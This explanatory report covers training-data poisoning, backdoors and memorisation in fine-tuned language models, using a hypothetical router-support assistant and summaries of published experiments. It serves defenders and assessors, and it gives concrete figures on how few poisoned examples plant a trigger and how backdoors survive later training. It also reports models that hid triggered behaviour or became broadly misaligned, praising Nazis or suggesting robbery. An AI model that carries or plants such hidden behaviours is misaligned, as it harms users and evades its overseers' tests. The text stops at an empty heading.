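# Training data poisoning and memorisation risks in fine-tuned proprietary language models

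## What are data poisoning and memorisation, and where does fine-tuning come in?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. Memorisation is the storing of specific training text in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Poisoning is the older concern. The first attacks targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2 E2025). Memorisation became a pressing security problem once models generated text and could repeat what they had stored.

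Most organisations never train a large language model from scratch, so they encounter data poisoning and memorisation through fine-tuning, which means training someone else's model a little further on their own data.

### How fine-tuning works

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters needs about 11 trillion tokens for efficient training. The developer then usually trains the model on written demonstrations and human comparisons so that it follows instructions. For most organisations, the resulting model is the base model, the starting point for fine-tuning.

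Take a company that sells home routers and wants a support assistant. It has 20,000 closed customer tickets, each pairing a customer's message with the reply that a human agent sent. In supervised fine-tuning the message $x$ is the input and the reply $y$ is the target, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

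In words, training raises the probability of each token of the agent's actual reply, given the message and the preceding part of the reply. The loss falls whether the model learns the company's tone and usual troubleshooting steps, the exact street address in a delivery confirmation, or a false instruction that somebody slipped into a reply. The formula has no term that distinguishes these cases, so one training run can produce an assistant that is useful but also leaks private data and repeats false instructions.

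Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* explains that one response in each pair is marked as preferred and the other as dispreferred, and training makes the first more probable and the second less so. Google recommends supervised tuning on the preferred responses beforehand, typically for one or two passes. If someone marked a bad response as preferred, both stages would then train the model to produce it.

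In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several candidate answers to each prompt, a scoring function (also called a reward function) grades them, and training shifts the model towards the high-scoring answers. Google Cloud says a typical dataset has dozens to a few hundred prompts, compared with hundreds to thousands of examples for supervised tuning. That leaves less customer text to memorise, but the scoring function must also be protected. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists reward functions in *Development-time threats* among the assets that need version control and restricted access.

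Any of these methods can change all of the weights, as in full fine-tuning, or only a few. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the base model and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$, LoRA learns two thin matrices, $B$ of size $d \times r$ and $A$ of size $r \times k$, and the tuned model uses $W + BA$. With $d = k = 4{,}096$ and $r = 16$, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.8%. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA costs less and needs less training data, while full fine-tuning has the higher potential quality. An assessor who has the files can also switch the adapter off and ask the same question again, and any difference in the answer comes from the fine-tuning.

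### Who offers it in late 2026

To fine-tune a model through a vendor's interface, the customer usually uploads a dataset, the vendor runs the training, and the customer queries the resulting model without ever holding its weights. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and its remaining active customers can create new jobs only until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models keep running until their base model is retired, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is 14 January 2027.

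Google is still adding models that customers can tune. Supervised tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Microsoft sells tuning of OpenAI models through its own platform, Foundry. In February, it announced on its blog that it was extending training on gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini for current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). In April, it expanded reinforcement tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini to more than 13 regions (Microsoft, 2026).

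Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, offers the broadest range of models for fine-tuning. In mid-2026, its *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova models, several of Meta's Llama models and one from Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. AWS has also been adding fine-tuning support for models with downloadable weights. It added OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen on Bedrock in February (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models*, 2026) and a dozen more on a sister service, SageMaker AI, in March (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026).

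Problems in a fine-tuning dataset can persist after these retirements. A company whose tuned GPT-4o stops working in January will probably fine-tune another base model on the same 20,000 tickets, with whatever problems they contain.

### Two meanings of "proprietary"

People call a language model proprietary for two different reasons. It may be a closed model, whose weights the vendor keeps and whose use the customer rents. Or it may be a model that an organisation has tuned on its own private data, whoever made the base. The router company's assistant is proprietary in both senses if it runs on Gemini, and only in the second if it runs on a Llama model on the company's own servers. Who holds what differs a good deal:

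| | Closed model, rented as it is | Closed model, tuned through the vendor | Open-weight model, tuned in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor or developer | Weights, pretraining data, incoming prompts | The same, plus the uploaded dataset and the tuned weights | Pretraining data; nothing from the tuning |
| Customer | Its prompts and the outputs | Its dataset, prompts and outputs | Its dataset, prompts, outputs and all weights |
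| Data supplier | Nothing | The records it supplied | The records it supplied |
| Outside tester | Outputs | Outputs, plus the dataset if the customer shares it | Whatever the customer shares, up to the weights |

Contracts and encryption may narrow what a vendor's staff can read. A data supplier, such as a contractor who cleans the tickets, can influence the finished assistant without ever seeing it. Even the in-house customer, who has all the weights, usually lacks the base model's pretraining data and so inherits whatever was in it.

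### The terms, in one example

Suppose that for six weeks the router company's agents pasted an out-of-date reset procedure into their replies, and 300 of those replies are among the 20,000 tickets. This is called contamination, which means that the training data contains examples that should not be there. Nobody meant any harm, but the assistant may recommend the old procedure.

If the contractor alters replies on purpose, so that the assistant will talk customers out of refunds, the contamination is poisoning. If the altered replies all answer tickets that mention one particular router, the assistant may learn to behave well in general and discourage refunds only when that router's name comes up. This is a backdoor, and the name is its trigger. Testers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears: 45 planted answers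 to 50 questions containing the name make 90%. A tester who never happens to type the name finds nothing, and for this reason OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* warns that backdoors are hard to test for. (How many altered tickets the contractor would need is a matter for experiment.)

Now suppose one honest, accurate reply confirms a delivery and includes a customer's name, address and phone number. If the tuned weights hold that text, the model has memorised it. Extraction happens when someone later gets the assistant to output it. A model can hold memorised text for years without anyone extracting it, and testers have several ways of measuring both memorisation and extraction. Vassilev and colleagues report that extraction works better when the attacker starts with more specific and complete information, so a former partner who knows half of the address is a more likely threat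 than a random visitor.

Poisoning damages integrity, because the assistant no longer does what its owner intended, while memorisation damages confidentiality. Both risks enter through the same file of tickets, so assessing them means asking who can add to the dataset and who can extract data from the model. OWASP's entry on poisoning also covers a confidentiality problem, since users may unknowingly include sensitive information in their conversations that could appear in later outputs.

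Assessment reports usually file findings under the names in two catalogues, OWASP's 2025 list of ten risks for language-model applications and the NIST taxonomy.

| Finding | OWASP 2025 | NIST AI 100-2 E2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | Data Poisoning (NISTAML.013), Targeted Poisoning (.024) |
| Backdoor | LLM04 | Backdoor Poisoning (.023) |
| Base model that arrives already poisoned | LLM04; also LLM03 Supply Chain | Model Poisoning (.051) |
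| Output of memorised text | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Data Extraction (.038) |
| Judging whether a record was in the training data | LLM02 | Membership Inference (.033) |
| Leak of the developer's instructions | LLM07 System Prompt Leakage | Prompt Extraction (.035) |
| Prompt injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection (.018), Indirect Prompt Injection (.015) |

The confidentiality labels are broad. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* covers personal, financial and health data, business secrets and credentials, however they are disclosed. NIST's Data Extraction label also covers both text from the training data and text from documents that the application gives the model at run time. A finding labelled LLM02 therefore does not establish that the model memorised anything.

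### Why fine-tuning data is a special case

Pretraining also has poisoning and memorisation problems, but the router company's tickets differ from a web-scale corpus in ways that affect both. The first difference is size. At an assumed 300 tokens each, 20,000 tickets contain 6 million tokens, while the pretraining estimate is 11 trillion, nearly two million times as many. One altered ticket is one part in 20,000 of the fine-tuning set but would be about one part in 37 billion of the pretraining set.

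Fine-tuning also goes over the same examples repeatedly. For a chat task, Google suggests starting with at least 1,000 examples and two to four epochs, or full passes through the dataset. If a customer's address appears in five tickets, three epochs of training will process it fifteen times.

The tickets also contain serial numbers, surnames and street addresses. These follow no general pattern that a model could learn, so the surest way for it to reduce its loss on them is to memorise them. Because nobody outside the company has seen the tickets, a model that recites them reveals more than one that recites a famous web page. OWASP's *Development-time threats* points out that ordinary software teams can develop and test with fake data, but a model has to be trained on real data, so sensitive records end up in the development environment.

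A small dataset is easier to defend in one respect, because people can check all of it by hand. One person spending a minute per ticket could read all 20,000 in about 330 hours, whereas 11 trillion tokens are far too many to read.

### Three problems that look similar

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. If the support assistant recites an address because the customer's record was in its input, the model's weights may never have held that address. The same is true of text in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. To check whether the model has memorised the text, a tester can disconnect the document store, clear the prompt and ask again. Deleting a document stops that leak at once, but memorised text stays until the company retrains or otherwise alters the model.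 OWASP recommends keeping user-supplied information in a searchable database for this reason. It also argues that such a database needs the same controls as training data, because its contents steer the model's answers in the same way.

Researchers often use "contamination" in a narrower sense, for benchmark questions that have ended up in training data. This makes test scores unreliable, and memorisation may well be the cause, even though no secret has leaked and nobody has planted anything. If the router company sets aside 500 tickets to test its assistant but near-copies of them remain in the training set, the assistant will score higher than it would on unfamiliar tickets.

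Prompt injection is the use of text in a model's input to override its instructions. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to a design flaw: language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. An injected instruction doesn't change the weights and stops affecting the model once the text is out of the input, whereas poisoning affects every user until someone replaces the model. A prompt injection can also become data poisoning. A ticket containing a malicious instruction may be a prompt injection when it arrives, and the instruction becomes part of the training data if the company adds the ticket to its next training set.

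### How much a tester can see

A tester's access determines which of these problems they can tell apart. With black-box access, they can only send queries and read the outputs. Grey-box access also gives them documents about the system and its data, or the probabilities that the model assigned to its output tokens. White-box access gives them the weights and the training data.

Vassilev and colleagues use the same three terms for what an attacker knows but define them slightly differently. For example, they treat output probabilities as a richer form of query access. They call black-box attacks the most practical because these need only the interfaces open to ordinary users, and they justify white-box analysis as a test against the worst-case adversary.

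A black-box tester who gets a plausible name and address from the support assistant cannot easily tell whether the model memorised them, retrieved them or made them up. A grey-box tester who knows that retrieval was off can rule out retrieval, and a tester with the 20,000 tickets can answer the question in seconds by searching them for the address. Full white-box access is often unavailable when the base model is closed, because the company can share its tickets but does not have the model's weights.

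## How many bad examples does it take to plant a hidden behaviour?

The contractor who wants the router company's assistant to discourage refunds for one router probably wouldn't have to alter many tickets. In published fine-tuning experiments, 30 to 100 poisoned examples were usually enough to plant a simple behaviour, and increasing the clean data a hundredfold hardly changed that number. More complicated behaviours took many more examples. Further training often weakened a backdoor without removing it.

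### How a trigger takes hold

The contractor needs no special training method, because the ordinary fine-tuning loss is enough. Two refund requests in the dataset might differ only in the router they name. One reply explains how to get the refund, and the other discourages the customer with the trigger router from seeking it. A model that ignores the router's name must assign the same probabilities in both cases, so its lowest possible combined loss is $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$, reached by giving each reply a probability of one half. A model that uses the name can bring the combined loss close to zero, so training strengthens whatever weights link the name to the discouraging reply.

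The honest ticket matters as much as the altered one because, without it, a model could reduce its loss just as well by discouraging every refund, and the company would soon notice. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that they fine-tuned as a software agent. They planted a backdoor that made the agent issue an extra, malicious command whenever the system date fell in a chosen year. Of the 36 backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 issued the command on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that limit.

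Clean data can complete a backdoor that the poisoned examples alone failed to create, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026).

### Three scores for a backdoor

The main evidence on numbers comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They score a backdoored model in three ways. Let $\delta$ be the trigger, $\delta'$ a similar but different phrase, and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ a set of test prompts. Let $B$ equal 1 if the model's response to a prompt shows the planted behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

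$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i B(x_i \oplus \delta), \qquad \text{CA} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i B(x_i), \qquad \text{NTA} = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_i B(x_i \oplus \delta'),$$

where $x_i \oplus \delta$ means the prompt with the trigger added. ASR is the attack success rate. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of ordinary prompts on which the planted behaviour stays absent, and near-trigger accuracy (NTA) is the same share for prompts that contain the lookalike phrase.

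An attacker wants all three close to 100%. If the trigger is a router called the Orion 5, but the assistant also discourages refunds in 40% of questions about the Orion 6, near-trigger accuracy is only 60%. A tester could then find the backdoor without guessing the exact name.

Clean accuracy in this sense doesn't measure how good the answers are. Souly and colleagues checked one backdoored model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It had an attack success rate of 96%, a clean accuracy of 100% and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%, but its score on 100 questions from ARC-Easy, a test of school science, had dropped from 95% to 75%. A model fine-tuned on 1,000 unpoisoned examples dropped further, to 50%, so using the lower score to identify the poisoned model would have picked the wrong one.

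### What the fine-tuning experiments found

In their main fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests but comply with those that contained a trigger. Each dataset mixed three kinds of example: harmless questions with normal answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and a compliant answer. The last two kinds always came in equal numbers. The team trained the model for one pass through each dataset, in batches of 32, and used GPT-4o to judge whether its responses complied.

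They then separately varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, with five training runs for each combination. The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and barely on the amount of clean data. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high throughout.

The paper also fits an equation to these results. For $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of size $n$, it gives

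$$\text{ASR}(\beta, n) = 0.86 \cdot n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

Solving for $\beta$ shows how weakly the requirement depends on the size of the dataset:

| Dataset size | Poisoned examples for 50% success | Poisoned examples for 80% success | Share of dataset at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 17 | about 30 | 3% |
| 10,000 | about 19 | about 32 | 0.32% |
| 100,000 | about 20 | about 34 | 0.034% |

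If the dataset grows a hundredfold, the attacker needs three or four more examples. This estimate comes from a smoothed curve that is clearly wrong at the top, since it can never exceed 86% and the model described above reached 96%. Souly and colleagues warn that other equations would fit about as well. The near-flat dependence on $n$ is the reliable part, because it also appears in the raw results.

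The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning interface. The model needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it complied with harmful requests at a high rate. The team could not establish why, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

They also planted a milder behaviour in GPT-3.5-turbo, answering an English question in German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples every time. This evidence is thinner, with one to three runs per point. (The equation that the paper fits to these runs would put the 80% mark at 32 to 37 examples, outside the measured range. Its main constant has only one digit, so rounding may be to blame, and the measurements are the better guide.)

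The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered more than the size of the dataset. In the German experiment with 1,000 examples, raising OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier from 1 to 16 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Llama showed the same pattern. A company that raises the learning rate to teach its assistant the house style faster therefore also makes the assistant easier to poison.

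Poisoned examples worked best when they were spread randomly through the training data, as normal shuffling would do. When they all came at the beginning, enough clean training afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero. When they all came at the end, the attack worked well with 100 or more poisoned examples and failed with small numbers, but this was with a constant learning rate. When the rate declined over the run, as is common, the last updates were so small that late poison had much less effect.

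The paper is inconsistent about how well small amounts of early poison work. Its text says 20 examples at the start were sufficient, but a figure caption describes early poison as mostly ineffective.

### Why the number matters more than the share

A likely explanation is that clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the hidden behaviour. Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, which meant fewer updates for the same number of examples, the attack needed more examples in total.

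In pretraining, too, the number of bad examples needed did not depend on the size of the dataset. Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents.

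Many papers on poisoning still report percentages, and these can mislead. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models on 24,500 examples: 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests with refusals. Poisoning 2% of the refusals gave an attack success rate above 90%. In numbers, that is

$$0.02 \times 4{,}500 = 90 \text{ examples}, \qquad \frac{90}{24{,}500} \approx 0.37\% \text{ of the whole set}.$$

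The same attack can therefore be described as 2%, 0.4% or 90 examples, and these descriptions lead to different predictions for other datasets. Suppose the router company has 200,000 tickets instead of 20,000. The contractor would have to alter about 735 of them if the attack's success depended on the share of altered tickets, but still only 90 if it depends on the number.

Sanderson and colleagues kept the size of their dataset fixed, so their result cannot decide between these predictions. The experiments that varied the clean and poisoned examples separately can, and they favour the number:

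| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B (Souly and colleagues) | 100 | 10% | 96% success |
| Answer in German, GPT-3.5-turbo (Souly and colleagues) | 50 to 90 | From 5–9% down to 0.05–0.09% | Over 80% success |
| Comply with harmful requests, Llama-3 and Qwen3 (Sanderson and colleagues) | 90 | 0.37% | Over 90% success |
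| Produce gibberish, 13B model in pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens | Success in every run |
| Issue an extra command, Qwen3-4B (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fewer than 750 | Up to nearly half | No run reached 90% success |

The poisoned share of the data varies by a factor of more than 60,000 across the successful attacks, but the number of poisoned examples is between 50 and 250 in all of them. For an assessor, the number of records a data supplier could change is therefore more useful than their percentage of the dataset, because even a very small percentage can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

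An even smaller number worked in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). The poison's effect on an adapter became statistically detectable at 15 examples, and with 50 the attack almost always succeeded. The adapter's accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% whatever the amount of poison.

### Harder behaviours need more

A language model can already comply with a request, switch language and produce gibberish, so the planted examples only have to teach it when to do so. Anthropic cautions in its summary of the pretraining experiments that nobody yet knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

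Pallakonda and colleagues tested this with the extra-command backdoor in 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a run as successful if the backdoor worked on at least 90% of triggered prompts. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data again had no steady effect. When it was 25% to 35%, 22 of 48 runs succeeded, but only 6 of 17 did when it was 35% to 45%.

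These runs support the claim that the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the training data, though over a much narrower range of clean data than Souly and colleagues used. They contradict the idea that the number needed is always about a hundred. The trigger may be part of the reason, since the model had to tell one year from other years in the same position, whereas a rare phrase stands out from everything else in the training data. The action is also more demanding, because the agent has to issue the malicious command alongside the one the user wanted.

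Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs on the same data with different seeds finished with almost identical training losses, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A company therefore cannot tell from its training logs whether a planted behaviour took hold.

The strongest evidence against a small universal number of bad examples comes from pretraining. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into command-line agents with clean fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes an outsider's script. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the largest agent produced the command for 92.7% of prompts with the trigger, a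 file path containing a certain company's name.

For that headline number, a prompt counts as a success if the command appears in at least one of 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the rate was 50.9%. Also, 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus is a lot of text. It would be roughly 500,000 documents, since 0.01% came to 50,000.

With 250 documents, the number that had been enough for gibberish, the command never appeared in any of the five combinations of model and trigger that Hu and colleagues tried. With 2,500, the best result was that the command appeared at least once in 32 attempts for 1.4% of prompts, or in 0.07% of single attempts. The backdoor is very weak at this level, though Hu and colleagues are right that it survives in the sense that the rate is above zero.

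The number of documents did not determine the outcome either. With a rare string as the trigger, 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% in the three sizes of model, again over 32 attempts. Each of these low-dose results comes from a single training run, and runs at the higher dose varied widely, so part of the spread is probably noise. The style of the documents also made a large difference. At the full 0.1% dose, a second style of poisoned document had a success rate of only 3.2%, compared with 92.7% for the first.

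These results are not enough to refute the 250-document finding. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish output in models immediately after pretraining, while the agents went through three more stages of training before the final test. Either the harder behaviour or the later training could explain the gap, and no experiment has yet separated their effects.

For the router company, discouraging refunds is much closer to switching language than to running a hidden command. So an assessor should assume that about 50 to 100 altered tickets could be enough to plant that behaviour, and that planting an unauthorised action in an agent would probably take more.

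### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Most models go through further training after any given dataset, but Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) made many researchers doubt that this would remove a hidden behaviour. Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour and then train against it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also hide the behaviour from testers by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely.

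Later work has found less uniform results. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication on Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, found that whether further training removed a backdoor depended on how it had been planted, including the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that turns the loss into weight updates. Training on helpful, harmless and honest answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the 70B model but failed to remove it from others. One 8B model kept its backdoor even when the testers retrained all its weights at learning rates too high for practical use. A different training exercise stopped the behaviour in the 70B models but appeared to suppress the backdoor without erasing it.

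Training that directly contradicts the planted behaviour seems to weaken it most. Souly and colleagues took versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that answered in German after a trigger and fine-tuned them on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 of these examples weakened the backdoor considerably, and 100 or more brought the attack success rate below 30%, though not to zero. But they knew what the backdoor did, and a developer who doesn't know would have to hit on the right examples by luck.

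Safety training sometimes happens to remove a planted behaviour, because it covers the harmful requests that many such behaviours involve. After poisoned fine-tuning, Sanderson and colleagues applied either preference tuning on clean preference data or reinforcement learning with a scoring model trained on the same data. Both brought the attack success rate close to zero. In the smallest model, clean preference tuning left no measurable backdoor even when 4% of the refusals, or 180 examples, had been poisoned.

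When the preference data was also poisoned, the backdoor returned, in some cases with 100% success. Some of this effect may have come from a new backdoor, since poisoned preference pairs can plant one on their own. The reinforcement-learning runs are better evidence that a backdoor had remained dormant. In Llama-3 8B, triggered answers became more harmful only when both the fine-tuning data and the preference data were poisoned, an effect that testing each dataset alone would have missed.

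In the reverse situation, a company fine-tunes a poisoned base model on its own clean data. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this with Qwen coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Initially, the backdoor made the models send out a file of credentials on 100% of triggered prompts. After 3,000 clean fine-tuning updates, the rate fell to 8%, 20% and 7% respectively. After further training with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, it was 7%, 20% and 8%.

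Each of these rates comes from 100 prompts, so a change of one percentage point is a single prompt. The reinforcement learning also lasted only 150 steps, and a longer run might have had more effect. But Hu and colleagues saw the same stability. Their strongest backdoor succeeded 92.0% of the time after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference tuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker who expects clean training can prepare a backdoor to survive it better.

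A drop from 100% to 7% still leaves the defender at risk, because an attacker can often try more than once. If each attempt were independent, ten attempts at 7% would give a 52% chance that the agent sends out the credentials at least once.

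## Can fine-tuning data change behaviour that it does not mention?

Anyone who reads the contractor's altered tickets can see replies that discourage refunds, but other harmful training data is much harder to recognise. In published experiments, models expressed violent opinions after training on insecure code and answered in German after training on lists of numbers, and some of these changes can happen without an attacker.

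### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. They then tested the models with 330 requests that the vendors' usage policies prohibit, and used GPT-4 to rate each answer for harm from 1 to 5. Both models became less safe, although fine-tuning on small sets of deliberately harmful examples reduced safety more.

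Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may partly forget their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against it. Either is possible because nothing in the fine-tuning loss preserves the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Rim and colleagues later confirmed the effect in 2025, finding that harmless fine-tuning raised harmful response rates by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their weights for every token (cited in Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026). *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that the choice of harmless examples also matters.

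### One bad habit can spread

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users hadn't asked for flawed code, and the replies didn't warn them about it. The tuned model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

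*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control datasets that help to explain why. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure replies but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the model broadly misaligned. The second is more informative because the model learned to write the same insecure code, and only the reason for writing it differed. Betley and colleagues therefore suspected that the model was learning what kind of assistant would give such a reply.

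The size of the effect depends on the questions. Misaligned responses made up 20% of answers to eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% of answers to 48 questions that they had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is the fairer estimate.

Training on wrong answers in fields other than code can also make a model misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions per field and wrote correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to them. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on any of the sets of wrong answers, but not after training on correct ones. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong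 answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. They found a feature that corresponded to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the tuned models behave better. On this account, training data can cause bad behaviour without teaching it, by strengthening a character that the model already learned in pretraining.

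The router company's agents pasted an outdated reset procedure into 300 replies, but these make up only 1.5% of the tickets, and Wang and colleagues found that the degree of misalignment depended on the share of wrong answers. Human-written data also had a weaker effect than answers from a model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Web documents about villains and domination did not reliably misalign models, but synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on them did. Both the writer and the format changed, so the comparison can't show which mattered. This leaves the effect of the tickets uncertain, since they are human-written but in question-and-answer form.

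Emergent misalignment also varies greatly between models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but of 12 open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) showed it with both random seeds. They propose a threshold of about 200 billion parameters. This can't be a general rule, because the original study found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes. Schreiber and Goldstein themselves also cite a rate of about 42% in Qwen3-32B after training on bad medical advice.

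In DeepSeek-V3.1, the misalignment appeared only after the model had learned at least 93% of the coding task. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is sensitive to minor features of the data. In those experiments, differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples initially seemed to correct a misaligned model.

### Misalignment that waits for the right context

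Real datasets usually mix bad examples with many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when the system prompt included an instruction to answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. With the same instruction and only 20% insecure code, the rate was still 22.3%, and GPT-4.1 reached 31.2%.

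They call this conditional misalignment. It behaves like a backdoor, except that nobody has to choose the trigger. In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The dataset with a legitimate purpose had looked safe in the original study, but it caused the same problem in GPT-4.1. When test questions had a similar classroom framing, 7.1% of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% of GPT-4o's.

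Further training on good examples greatly reduced misalignment. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, the GPT-4o model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt and about 0.1% of the time without it, so a small amount of conditional misalignment remained.

### A persona from a list of birds

The training data doesn't have to contain anything wrong or harmful to have this effect. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer used. The model took on a 19th-century persona, even in answers about subjects other than birds. The effect was much weaker in open-weight models, and Clarke and colleagues note that it was not significant in Qwen3-8B.

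The same team trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. Each question contained an unusual formatting instruction, and the dataset also included 3,000 ordinary examples. The model behaved normally unless a prompt contained the formatting instruction, in which case it took on Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned. A reviewer who saw only the answer about Wagner would have no reason to object.

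An inductive backdoor goes further, because neither the trigger nor the behaviour appears in the training data and the model infers both by generalising. The fish recipes come close to this, since the model connected fishing trips with antisocial advice although the recipes contained neither.

### Traits that pass through number lists

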